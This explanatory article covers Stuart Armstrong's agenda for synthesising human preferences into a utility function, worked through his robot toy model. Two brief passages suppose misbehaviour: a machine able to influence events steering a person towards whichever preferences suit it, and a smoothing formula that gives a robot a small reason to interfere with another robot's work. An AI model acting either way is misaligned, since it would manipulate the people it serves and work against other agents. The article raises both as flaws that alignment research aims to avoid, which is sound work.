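# Stuart Armstrong's toy model for synthesising preferences into one utility function

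## The research agenda behind the toy model

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to work out what people want, so that a machine can act on it. Much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, depends on some version of it. The usual end product is a utility function, which gives every possible situation a single number, with higher numbers for better situations. A machine with a utility function can compare any two outcomes and pick the better one, but people's own preferences are not this orderly.

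In October 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked example of turning untidy preferences into a single utility function. The preferences are those of an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") and has muddled views about where they belong. The example illustrates a research agenda for doing the same with a human's preferences, which Armstrong had posted as version 0.9 that June.

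In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the agenda, Armstrong calls human values "contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined". For example, someone may want to be thin and also want cake. Moods change, and the order in which a person hears the facts can change their judgment. Armstrong thinks he can deal with these problems fairly easily by considering only a short period of time and removing any incentive for the AI to influence the answers.

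Underdefinition worries Armstrong more. Nobody has ever considered most situations. Suppose an elected leader starts to govern in an authoritarian way. People think they should resist tyranny, but also that they should put up with a democratic result and vote again. This case has features of both tyranny and democracy, so they have no existing preference to apply. His stranger example is a subspecies of humans bred to want to be slaves, though they do not enjoy it. The ordinary objection to slavery relies heavily on coercion, which is missing here. An AI able to reshape societies and minds could produce many such cases.

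### Why behaviour is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn what people want by inferring a reward function from their behaviour. It works tolerably if the person chooses well or makes only random mistakes. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what a person wants and how competently they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

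The set-up has three parts. A policy, π, lists what the person does in every state. A reward function, R, scores each action in each state. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Still, every reward function belongs to a pair that fits, because some planner outputs π whatever the reward.

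Suppose a woman climbs the stairs every morning even though there is a lift. She may love stairs and be perfect at getting what she loves, hate stairs and be perfectly bad at avoiding them, or want nothing at all and climb by reflex.

Scientists normally break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation, but surprisingly, simplicity does not break this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For any pair that fits, including the one a sensible friend would endorse, running the planner on the reward gives π in one step. From π, a few more short instructions build each of the three silly explanations: a reward of 1 for whatever she does, with a planner that maximises it; the same reward with a minus sign, with a planner that minimises it; and a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores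 rewards. None of these can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost no length, so a learner that favours short explanations cannot distinguish her real reward function from its exact opposite.

The proof needs a "reasonable" programming language, one in which those small operations are short, since a contrived language can make anything short. The companion claim, that the sensible account of a person is longer than the silly ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it from cases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. A full account of a person would have to state why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and by exactly how much. They use an earlier theorem to show what is at stake. Whatever a machine in this position does, some reward function that fits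 the observed behaviour makes the machine's policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Yet people constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose one candidate, resource rationality, which treats human errors as the sensible use of limited time and brainpower. It would rule out many silly explanations, but it is still an assumption that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann had already judged related ideas extremely hard to apply in practice.

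### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong's normative assumption is that preferences sit in mental models, the internal pictures people use to imagine an outcome and judge it good or bad. Someone who lies usually knows it, because their words don't match their internal model. Two people who behave identically could have different mental models, so the impossibility result does not apply to these models. Armstrong acknowledges that nothing in nature compels this definition. It also requires researchers to find out what happens inside people's heads. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says this half of the project matters most, although people prefer to argue about the other half. He looks to neuroscience for much of it, and in the meantime to indirect evidence, such as what people say when they have no reason to lie.

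Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two situations in a person's mental model that differ in one respect, with all else equal. For example, a man on his way to the cinema would like a friend to come along. His model contains the film, himself and the friend's presence or absence, and the rest of the universe could change without affecting it. *Partial preferences and models* uses the example of deciding whether to run or walk. The person's model might include tiredness and the looks of passers-by, or just one variable, such as a monster behind them.

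Every partial preference has a weight, a number that measures its strength. For example, a person may have a mild wish for company at the film and an overwhelming desire for chocolate. In the toy model, the weight sets both the preference's target gap in utility and its influence on the result.

Very few of these preferences are active at any moment. Armstrong remarks in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that while writing he is thinking about getting his ideas across, not about his taste in music, though he could call it to mind at once if asked. Finding the inactive preferences therefore requires asking about them. A one-step hypothetical is a short imagined question meant to reveal a preference without leading the person to a new one. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a long build-up that could talk the listener into something is not.

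Some short questions prompt long answers. Armstrong asked himself whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% risk that all of them would die. He found himself weighing the object's history, the pleasure of millions of future visitors and the years the firefighters had left to live. He counts such an answer as several partial preferences connected by reasoning, whereas a flat "no object is worth a life" would count as a single partial preference.

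A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as the wish to be more generous, or the wish that one's desire to stay thin outweighed one's desire for cake more often. An identity preference concerns what sort of agent one is or what one does oneself. For example, Armstrong wants to understand black holes himself, which differs from wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world, and by default he combines them differently. A synthesis meta-preference is about how the combining procedure should work. For example, a philosopher might want simple principles to get extra weight.

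### From fragments to one function

Armstrong calls the whole procedure synthesis. In order, the steps are:

1. Elicit the partial preferences and their weights, using one-step hypotheticals.
2. Ground them, that is, work out which things in the world the person's internal concepts refer to (the problem of symbol grounding). Armstrong's test is prediction. If a pattern of brain activity supposedly means "hunger" but appears only when the person is having sex, the reading is wrong. In unfamiliar cases he falls back on the web of connotations, the features that normally occur together with a concept. "Natural" suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas stretch further than "natural" does.
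3. Group similar preferences and extend them. A fear of being mugged becomes a dislike of violence and theft in general.
4. Combine the weighted preferences into one utility function, which the toy model does by energy minimisation, choosing the function whose gaps least violate them.
5. Adjust the weights according to the meta-preferences, and combine again.

Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to handle the third step. A reader objected that he wanted positive conscious experiences to exist but had no idea how to extend that wish to every physical system without first knowing which systems are conscious. Armstrong answered that this difficulty belongs under grounding, the previous step, and agreed that machine learning could not yet handle it.

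Armstrong says that he constructs the utility function rather than discovers it, because another designer could have picked different steps, or different rules within them. Some moral theories hold that each person has one true utility function. Armstrong thinks none of them comes with a working method for finding it, and that it would be dangerous to build a machine as though one did. A critic raised the opposite worry, that if some moral theory is true, a synthesis of ordinary preferences might apply it to only a small part of the future. Armstrong said he would defer to anyone with a compelling case for such a theory, but that he thought such a case was unlikely to appear.

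He is just as wary of reflective equilibrium, in which people refine their preferences until preferences and meta-preferences agree. Very simple preferences reach that agreement easily, and a person's preferences may change greatly before they reach it. He imagines someone who keeps wanting to be more compassionate, and becoming so, until they value rocks as much as humans. He therefore aims for an adequate result that stays near its starting point. He also hopes, so far without proof, that the details of the procedure will not matter much, so that a person torn evenly between two moral theories would not face disaster because the machine estimated the split as 45 to 55. In the later *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, he concedes that any way of handling these conflicts will be contentious, and gives that as a reason to write one down where others can criticise it.

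### Why a utility function

People are far from having utility functions, so Armstrong's choice to construct one needs a defence. His main reason is stability. Someone who would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie and maple pie for mousse could keep trading forever. In practice people notice the circle and stop, at a point that depends on who offered what first. Armstrong expects that people who can one day edit their own minds will face a similar pressure to become consistent, and he sees a mild form of it in investment bankers who have trained themselves to maximise expected money. If preferences are going to turn into a utility function anyway, he would rather start with a good one than let them drift. His second reason is that a utility function is easier to transfer between agents or situations than other ways of stating goals.

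Armstrong adds that nothing is lost in principle, because a utility function can represute almost any pattern of preference. For example, a morality of strict rules becomes a function that assigns one to obeying every rule and zero to breaking any. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this flexibility is a problem. Without limits on its form, a utility function can "explain" any record of choices by assigning one to exactly what happened, which is the same problem as in the example of the woman on the stairs. Armstrong also admits that a function like the rule-follower's may not behave as people expect utility functions to.

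In a comment, one reader of the agenda accepted the need for a formal synthesis but doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object. Suppose a designer wants a robot that accepts correction, and has a detector that scores decision processes for this quality. Because a utility function scores states of the world, the designer must convert world states into decision processes and detector scores into utilities, and each conversion can introduce more errors. No reply from Armstrong appears under the comment. His closest response is in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he says he is not entirely sure whether good alternatives exist, and that those he has met are ad hoc, incomplete or vague. He had devised one himself, for an agent whose preferences depend on the order of its choices, but would never seriously suggest building it.

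Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, but in this case it would not. The researchers call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete in this way. A utility function cannot represent such gaps, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

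Their own model of human choice, much like Armstrong's, begins with separate evaluations that a later stage tries to combine, but that stage can leave some pairs unranked. They also dispute the stability argument, holding that a rational agent's preferences need not be coherent everywhere. Armstrong does not appear to have published a reply. The debate continues in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which criticises current training methods for treating people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises a difficulty that applies directly to one-step hypotheticals, since adding an "incommensurable" box to the questionnaire helps only if people can reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference.

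Even if Armstrong is right about stability, his claim is about what happens to preferences under pressure. It does not show that a person's present values already have the form of a utility function. Where those values have a gap, the synthesis has to fill it with a number, and if the person has no relevant meta-preference, that number comes from the designer's default.

### From the agenda to the robot

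Between July and September 2019, Armstrong worked towards a full example in a series of posts he called toy model pieces, backtracking a good deal along the way. His first formal definition of a partial preference compared just two sets of otherwise identical worlds, and he found that it could not express "the more people smile, the better". He moved to a general ordering of worlds, which could express that but also far too much else, and then to a rule that links each world to the same world with one thing changed, such as one person fewer. His earlier method for combining preferences turned each partial preference into a utility function over all worlds and added these up, but *Toy model piece #5* shows that this fails on a set of only five equally weighted preferences. The full model uses energy minimisation instead.

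Armstrong wanted *Full toy model for preference learning* to make the research agenda easier to understand, to show where it works and where it fails, and to give critics something specific to criticise. Working on the model had already led him to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the agenda's.

Armstrong had hoped to use a real agent from the machine-learning literature, one with several overlapping and slightly contradictory models of its world. He could not find a good example, especially one transparent enough to analyse in writing, so he invented the robot and hoped that a real system would replace it in later versions. Because the robot is invented, its preferences are already listed. Armstrong also assumes that its concepts are grounded, writes the noise in its answers himself, and states that machine learning would recognise it as noise. He therefore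 largely stipulates the first three steps of the agenda, and the calculation carries out only the last two.

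## Combining the robot's conflicting comparisons

The robot works in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins. Rubes and bleggs appear on the belt, which moves one square to the right at each of a thousand timesteps. Anything that goes off the right-hand end leaves the room for good. The robot can move one square in any of the four compass directions, and it can pick up or put down one object at a time in a neighbouring square. If it steps onto an occupied square, it crushes whatever is there. One bin is for rubes, another is for bleggs, and the other two have no role yet.

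In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong imagines that the robot was trained sloppily and so has many overlapping mental models of its job. When asked in many different phrasings to compare two places for a single object, it gives slightly different answers, so each partial preference has an average weight and a standard deviation. The first calculation uses only the averages.

| Preference | Weight for a rube | Weight for a blegg |
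|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Correct bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | none |
| Any belt square over the next one to the right (or over leaving the room) | 1 | 1 |
| One floor tile over another | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |

The robot cares less about bleggs, so Armstrong subtracts 3 from each of the first four weights. This would give the preference for floor over belt a weight of −1, but weights cannot be negative, so he treats that preference as missing, which causes a problem later.

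The first three rows conflict. A rube in its own bin is 12 better than a rube on the floor, which is 12 better than a rube in the wrong bin. These add up to a difference of 24 between the two bins, but the robot answers 20 when asked about them directly. Armstrong avoids this problem for most other comparisons by having the robot work in steps. For instance, it compares the rube bin with the belt by comparing the bin with the floor and then the floor with the belt. The two bins are an exception because the robot also has a direct answer for them.

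This contradiction is mild because all three answers rank the correct bin best and the wrong bin worst, and differ only in the distances between the options.

### Why adding the preferences fails

Armstrong's earlier method used one utility function per preference and added them up. Each function assigned ½ to the better outcome, −½ to the worse one and 0 to everything else, all multiplied by the preference's weight.

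This method fails on five preferences in *Toy model piece #5*, all of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E. A wins two comparisons, so it scores 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1. The method therefore ties A with B, even though the person prefers A to B. If the person also prefers B to some sixth outcome F, B moves ahead of A simply because someone asked more questions about B.

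The method also counts the same evidence twice. If the only preferences are A over B and B over C, the gap between A and C is 1. Adding A over C raises it to 2, even though the first two preferences already implied that A is better than C. For the robot's rube preferences, addition would put the two bins 32 apart, more than both the direct answer of 20 and the indirect answer of 24.

### The energy formula

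Energy minimisation chooses the utility function U that makes this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢ × average over pairs of [wᵢ(Ûᵢ(H) − Ûᵢ(G)) − (U(H) − U(G))]²

The index i runs over the partial preferences, and wᵢ is the weight of preference i. Each preference covers one or more pairs of outcomes, where G is the worse and H the better. Ûᵢ is the preference's own normalised utility, in which one step up is worth 1. For a preference with a single pair, the first term in the square brackets is therefore wᵢ, the target gap. The second term is the gap that U gives. The formula squares the difference, averages it over the preference's pairs so that a preference with many pairs does not dominate the others, and multiplies by the weight again.

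Each preference can be pictured as a spring between two outcomes. The preference's weight determines both the spring's natural length and its stiffness. The outcomes come to rest where the total energy in the springs is lowest.

Suppose the robot prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, all with weight 1. By symmetry, B's utility is halfway between the other two, at a distance x from each. The total squared error is 2(1 − x)² + (1 − 2x)², which is smallest at x = 2/3, so the gap between A and C is 4/3. This lies between the 1 given by the direct preference and the 2 given by adding the two preferences that go through B. Extra evidence that A is only slightly better than C now makes the gap smaller.

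The other two outcomes in Armstrong's example, D and E, are each compared only with B, so both end up 1 below it. C ends up only 2/3 below B because its direct comparison with A raises it. As a side effect, the result ranks C above D and E, though the person has never compared C with either and preferred B to all three by the same amount.

### The robot's values

For rubes, set the floor at zero and let x be the value of the correct bin. The wrong bin is then worth −x, again by symmetry. The total to minimise is 20(20 − 2x)² + 2 × 12(12 − x)². Setting its derivative to zero and dividing out the common factor leaves

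20(20 − 2x) + 12(12 − x) = 0,

so x = 544/52, or 10.46. The direct answer alone would give 10 and the two floor comparisons alone would give 12. The result is closer to 10 because the direct preference has the larger weight and also acts on the whole distance between the bins.

The same steps for bleggs give 17(17 − 2x) + 9(9 − x) = 0, so x = 8.60, which is between 8.5 and 9. Putting a rube in the rube bin therefore adds 10.46 to the robot's utility, and putting it in the blegg bin subtracts 10.46. For a blegg, the blegg bin adds 8.60 and the rube bin subtracts 8.60.

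The decimals matter only when the robot has to choose which objects to sort. Suppose it has time to move either five rubes or six bleggs from the floor to their bins. Moving the rubes scores higher under the synthesised values, 52.3 to 51.6. If the robot had used only its direct answers about the two bins, moving the bleggs would have scored higher, 51 to 50.

### Bleggs on the belt

The formula fixes the relative utilities of outcomes joined by a chain of comparisons. If no chain joins two groups of outcomes, adding a constant to every utility in one group doesn't change the energy, so the formula doesn't determine how the groups compare. Armstrong therefore shifts each group so that its average utility is zero.

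This rule gives bleggs odd values, as Armstrong admits. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt, so the belt squares form a separate group with the outcome of leaving the room. Each step to the right is worse by 1. The group's values average zero, so the four squares are worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, and leaving is worth −2. A blegg at the left-hand end of the belt is thus worth more than a blegg on the floor. Armstrong says that common sense would never make the values positive.

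A reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why unlinked groups should have equal averages. Armstrong replied that nothing in the data distinguishes the groups, and that he was also thinking about how the result would behave when added to a utility function that does distinguish them. But an average depends on how many outcomes are in the group. Changing the belt's length to 18 squares, without changing the robot's preferences, would make the leftmost square worth 9, more than the 8.60 for a blegg in its own bin.

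The anomaly does little harm in the original room. The robot can lift objects off the belt, so the value of a square matters only for objects still there after the last timestep. Otherwise only the penalty for leaving counts, and one of the robot's meta-preferences later removes the belt values. The anomaly also depends on an arbitrary detail of the example. If Armstrong had cut the blegg weights by 15% rather than subtracting 3, floor over belt would have had a weight of 1.7, which would have linked the two groups.

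Rubes do have that link, but applying Armstrong's formula directly does not reproduce the −4.44 he gives as the change in utility when a rube leaves the room. Four pairs compare the floor with a belt square, each with a target gap of 2, and four steps to the right each have a target of 1. These targets conflict, because four squares spaced 1 apart cannot all be 2 below the floor. The least-energy compromise puts the squares at −1.64, −1.93, −2.07 and −2.36, and leaving at −3.36.

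If the weight of 2 instead fixes only the average of the four squares, they take the values −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5, and a rube leaving lowers utility by 4.5. This is closer to Armstrong's 4.44 but still doesn't match it, and he does not show his working. Whichever number is right, the robot has a reason to stop rubes from leaving, and the bin values stay the same because the belt connects to them only through the floor.

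### What counts as one preference

Armstrong assumes that machine learning can correctly group the robot's related answers before any of this arithmetic. It combines the different phrasings of a question into one preference with an average weight, and it treats the floor tiles as interchangeable, so that the weights of 0.001 can be ignored.

If the learning system treats two phrasings of the question about rubes and the two bins as separate questions, it enters the 20-weight preference twice. The equation becomes 40(20 − 2x) + 12(12 − x) = 0, and the value of a correctly sorted rube falls from 10.46 to 10.26. This small change is enough to reverse the choice between five rubes and six bleggs, since five rubes are now worth 51.3.

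Ungrouped answers also introduce a bias. If the robot answers 16 to one phrasing and 24 to another, grouping them gives a preference of weight 20. Leaving them separate gives a gap of 20.8, because the larger answer has more influence as well as a larger target. This would inflate the preferences of a person whose answers vary widely with the wording.

Splitting a preference also changes the result, because the formula averages within a preference but adds across preferences. Armstrong treats "moving right is bad" as one preference with four pairs. If each pair were a separate preference, the computed penalty for a rube leaving would rise from 3.36 to 3.82. No obvious fact about a mind settles whether it contains one dislike of moving right or four.

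### Strength and importance

The weight combines a preference's strength and its importance. Armstrong says these could vary independently in agents generally, but mostly seem to go together in humans. This is convenient because each question needs only one number as its answer.

The formula works well in one simple case. If a person has a preference of weight 7 for cake over staying thin and another of weight 5 the other way, the formula gives a gap of 2, the difference between the weights. But someone may be certain that they slightly prefer tea to coffee and have only a vague hunch that moving abroad would be a disaster, and the formula gives the hunch far more influence.

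Firm indifference is even harder to record. If a person has thought carefully and concluded that two outcomes are equally good, their preference has a weight of zero, which removes the comparison from the sum. The formula then gives the same result as it would for someone who had never considered the question. This was part of the problem with the bleggs. A definite judgment that the floor and the belt were equally good would have connected the two groups, but the formula has no way to include that judgment.

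Statisticians had already studied a close relative of Armstrong's rule that keeps the two quantities separate. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, set out a method, now known as HodgeRank, for ranking items such as films from incomplete ratings. For each pair of films they take the average difference between the scores that viewers gave them. They then look for one score per film, s, that minimises

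Σ wᵢⱼ [(sⱼ − sᵢ) − Yᵢⱼ]²,

where Yᵢⱼ is the measured difference between films i and j, and wᵢⱼ is the number of viewers who rated both. If every preference has a single pair, Armstrong's formula is the special case in which w and Y are the same number. In HodgeRank a thousand viewers who see no difference between two films count as strong evidence of a tie, because Y is zero and w is large.

Squared error is also a choice. Jiang and colleagues discuss a version that adds up absolute errors instead, which is less sensitive to extreme answers. For the robot's rubes, it would keep the bins exactly 20 apart, as in the direct answer, and the floor could lie anywhere from 8 to 12 below the rube bin. Squaring spreads the disagreement over all three comparisons and gives a single answer.

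### The conflict left over

The robot's answers are never circular, so Armstrong's example does not test the rule on the circular preferences he uses to argue for utility functions, such as those behind the endless trade in mousse and pies. Suppose the three dessert preferences all have weight 1. Each gap has a target of 1, but the three gaps must add up to zero around the circle. Energy is lowest when every gap is zero, so the synthesised function gives all three desserts equal utility.

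That may be a reasonable way to stop the trading, but it gives a person with three definite preferences the same function as someone who does not care about dessert. Someone with opposing preferences of weight 100 and 98 likewise gets the same gap of 2 as someone with one mild, unopposed preference. In both cases the conflict shows up only in the energy that remains after minimisation, which Armstrong's procedure does not use.

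Jiang and colleagues do use the leftover error. They argue that a ranking is incomplete without a "certificate of reliability", which they calculate from that error. One version, the cyclicity ratio, is the remaining weighted squared error divided by the weighted sum of the squared original differences. It is 0 when the comparisons fit together perfectly and 1 for the dessert circle, where no ranking explains any of the differences. It is about 0.006 for the robot's three rube comparisons and about 0.0006 for the corresponding blegg comparisons. By this measure the robot's preferences are almost perfectly consistent, so a method that handles them well may still do badly on a person's preferences.

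Real data can be much less consistent. When Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings, comparing only scores that the same customer had given in the same month, the best of their three versions had a ratio of 0.30. Most of the inconsistency came from two sets of three films that both included *Witness* and *October Sky*. They concluded that the ranking of those two films should not be trusted, but that the rest of the ranking could be.

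Jiang and colleagues do not assume that conflicting comparisons are noise, since even one person can prefer things in a circle when judging by several criteria at once. When the circular part of the data is large, they see no reason to regard the overall ranking as more informative than the circles. Armstrong's procedure would still produce a utility function for such a person. Keeping the leftover error, which the minimisation already computes, would take almost no extra work and would show which comparisons to ask about again.

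## How meta-preferences and identity preferences change the result

So far, a correctly sorted rube is worth 10.46 and a correctly sorted blegg 8.60, based only on the robot's preferences about where objects should go. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong also gives the robot two meta-preferences, which are preferences about those preferences. One is that only preferences involving the bins should matter (weight 2), and the other is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike (weight 1). These meta-preferences change the other weights, and Armstrong then runs energy minimisation again.

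### Only the bins should matter

This meta-preference subtracts 2 from the weight of every preference that doesn't involve a bin. It affects the preference for rubes to be on the floor rather than the belt, which has a weight of 2, and the dislike of objects moving right, which has a weight of 1. Both weights fall to zero, which removes all the belt values, including the odd positive ones for bleggs.

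A weight of 2 is enough to erase these preferences, even though Armstrong has a rube's departure changing utility by −4.44, because the meta-preference acts on the weights of the preferences and not on the total utility. The −4.44 is the sum of several small preferences, including one for being on the belt at all and another that applies to each square travelled. If the belt had 100 squares, a blegg travelling from the first square to the exit would lower utility by 100, but the meta-preference would still erase this effect because it would all come from a single preference of weight 1.

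If the meta-preference had a weight of 1, the preference for floor over belt would be left with a weight of 1, and every belt square would be 1 worse than the floor. The dislike of moving right would disappear, and nothing else links leaving the room to any other outcome. Armstrong's rule for unlinked outcomes would then put leaving slightly above the belt squares, so the robot would rather lose a rube than have it end the episode on the belt.

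When discussing an earlier scheme, *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong gave a reason for preference weights to stop at zero. Someone can want to be thin, want to be fat, or want not to care about their weight. Wanting not to care should cancel a desire to be thin without creating a desire to be fat. Similarly, a robot that considers the belt irrelevant shouldn't start wanting rubes to fall off the end.

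### Treat rubes and bleggs alike

The second meta-preference moves each remaining weight by 1 towards the matching weight for the other kind of object. The table shows the results of this change and of a later adjustment for inconsistent answers. The values in the last column are recomputed from the weights.

| | Correct bin over wrong bin | Each comparison with the floor | Value of a sorted object |
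|---|---|---|---|
| Rubes, original weights | 20 | 12 | 10.46 |
| Rubes, after the symmetry adjustment | 19 | 11 | 9.84 |
| Rubes, after the penalty for inconsistency | 18 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Bleggs, original weights | 17 | 9 | 8.60 |
| Bleggs, after the symmetry adjustment | 18 | 10 | 9.22 |
| Bleggs, after the penalty for inconsistency | 17 | 8 | 8.40 |

The original weights differ by 3, so full symmetry would need a meta-preference of weight 1.5. Both kinds of object would then be worth about 9.53. Even the partial adjustment changes the robot's choice between five rubes and six bleggs. The rubes scored slightly higher before, but the bleggs now score higher, by 55.3 to 49.2.

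### A preference about the procedure

The robot also has a synthesis meta-preference. It thinks a preference should count for less if its strength varies a lot between phrasings of the question, so the procedure should subtract each weight's standard deviation before combining the weights. Armstrong's results imply standard deviations of 1 for the direct comparison between bins and 2 for each comparison with the floor. The subtraction lowers the value of a sorted rube to 9 and that of a sorted blegg to 8.40.

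Armstrong doesn't simply adopt this second result. He averages it with the standard one:

U = (d × U_standard + w × U_penalised) / (d + w)

Here w is the weight of the synthesis meta-preference and d is a default weight for the standard procedure. A sorted rube is worth 9.42 if both are 1, and 9.75 if d is 9.

The designer has to choose d, while w comes from the robot's answers. Ordinary meta-preferences don't require such a number, because only their size relative to the robot's other weights matters. In this example the choice has almost no effect on behaviour. A rube is worth 1.067 times as much as a blegg under the standard procedure and 1.071 times as much under the penalised one.

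It could matter much more for a person. *Resolving human values completely and adequately* mentions people who want to follow total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and who strongly prefer following it 100% to following it 99.99%. If d is above zero, the average includes some of the standard result, so these people can never get what they want. The average also depends on the scale of the two functions. Doubling every weight doubles every utility without changing any ranking, so a procedure that happened to produce larger numbers would have more influence than w alone would give it.

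### Two robots in the room

Armstrong next adds a second robot that sorts the same objects. Let U₃ be the utility from the first robot's sorting and U₃′ the utility from the second robot's. At the start, the first robot says it values both robots' work equally, which gives U₃ + U₃′.

Partway through the episode, the robot gives different answers. While its total is behind the other robot's, it mainly wants to raise its own. Once it has caught up, it no longer minds which robot does the sorting. Armstrong represents this as the smaller of 2U₃ and U₃ + U₃′. When the robot is behind, 2U₃ is smaller, so only its own work counts, and it counts double.

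Because real answers would be less clear-cut, he uses a smoothed minimum. One form, which he had used before for identity preferences, is a weighted average in which the smaller quantity gets more weight:

(A e^(−αA) + B e^(−αB)) / (e^(−αA) + e^(−αB))

Here A is 2U₃ and B is U₃ + U₃′. A larger α brings the result closer to the strict minimum. In the next table, each sorted rube counts as one point, α is 1, and the smoothed figures are in brackets.

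| Rubes sorted so far | Gain if the first robot sorts the next | Gain if the other robot sorts the next |
|---|---|---|
| First robot 1, other robot 3 | 2 (2.03) | 0 (−0.10) |
| First robot 3, other robot 3 | 1 (1.27) | 0 (0.27) |
| First robot 4, other robot 3 | 1 (0.97) | 1 (0.73) |

The negative number comes from the smoothing formula, not from the robot's answers. If the first robot is far enough behind, this formula makes it slightly worse off when the other robot succeeds, which gives it a small reason to interfere. Other smoothed minimums avoid this, such as −(1/α) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−αA) and e^(−αB).

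Armstrong justifies using a minimum with examples from his own preferences. He wants to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and he would be happy to work on only one of them if that did the most good, so he can add those preferences together. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, but he would object to a life that had only one of these. A smoothed minimum gives more weight to whichever preference is less satisfied. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he says the ideal is to copy how people actually trade off their preferences rather than to decide the rule in advance.

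### Overruling the robot's forecast

The robot was wrong at the start about what it would want later. If it has no relevant meta-preference, the designer must choose whether its current or its later view counts. If it strongly prefers to go by its later views, Armstrong's procedure uses the views it will actually have, so the result is the smoothed minimum, even though the robot expected those views to favour U₃ + U₃′.

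In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, someone who wants apples today makes a similar mistake by believing they will want apples tomorrow, when they will in fact want oranges. Asking only about today's preferences would repeat the mistake. Asking at several times could avoid it, as could relying on a meta-preference such as wanting to follow one's tastes as they change.

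Confidence doesn't make an answer reliable either. *Learning known information when the information is not* describes a person who says money is what they really want and, when asked again, says they are sure. A machine that assumes people know their own values would try to maximise the person's money. Armstrong wants the machine to keep asking questions, for example about a life in which the person has plenty of money but can't buy anything and everyone despises them.

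However, Armstrong doesn't think a later view is automatically the true one. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers what someone would want if they became poor. They don't have those preferences now and may never have them, and the preferences could depend on whether they became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. A machine that could influence events might choose the route to poverty that produced the most convenient preferences. The robot's case is easier because Armstrong stipulates its later answers.

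The robot example also corrects the robot's forecast of its later views without checking whether the robot would then still want to follow them. The robot may have wanted to follow them only because it expected them to be fair to both robots, and it might change its mind if it learned that they would be competitive. *Conditional meta preferences* points out that many meta-preferences depend on the facts in this way. For example, someone may want to give up a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster.

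### Are the weights in the same units?

Armstrong subtracts meta-preference weights from other weights, so both must be on the same scale. If the robot had reported all its preferences about objects on a scale ten times larger, energy minimisation alone would give the same ranking of outcomes. But the preference for floor over belt would have a weight of 20, and a meta-preference of weight 2 would hardly affect it.

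It is hard to say which question would put the weights of preferences and meta-preferences on the same scale. The weight of 12 for a rube in its bin rather than on the floor is a difference in value between two places. The weight of a meta-preference is the amount by which other weights should change, and a robot might have no sense of that amount. Armstrong's earlier scheme gave each value a weight from 0 to 100 and a separate endorsement of each other value from −1 to 1. This can distinguish a strong conviction that a desire should count slightly less from a weak conviction that it should not count at all. But the scheme multiplies the two numbers and adds the product to the other value's weight, so it still needs a common scale.

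Subtracting a fixed amount also affects weak preferences far more than strong ones. Suppose a person believes, with weight 2, that only their career should matter. The procedure would remove a hundred small pleasures of weight 1 or 2, but would only reduce a gambling habit from weight 20 to 18. Many people with that belief would rather lose the gambling habit and keep the small pleasures.

Measuring a meta-preference is difficult even when its meaning seems obvious. In a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner lists three things that "a smoker wants to quit" could mean. The smoker might accept a pill that stopped them smoking, might have certain feelings and ways of talking about quitting, or might edit an AI's code so that it didn't count smoking as a real preference. Any one of these could be true without the others, and each would suggest a different weight.

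### Order and self-reference

Armstrong lets each meta-preference refer only to preferences below it in an ordering. Without this rule, a meta-preference could change its own weight. "Simple preferences should count for more" is itself a simple preference, so it would increase its own weight, and the added weight would increase it further, without end. "Simple preferences should count for less" would reduce its own weight to zero. It would then have no effect, so its weight would return and the cycle would repeat.

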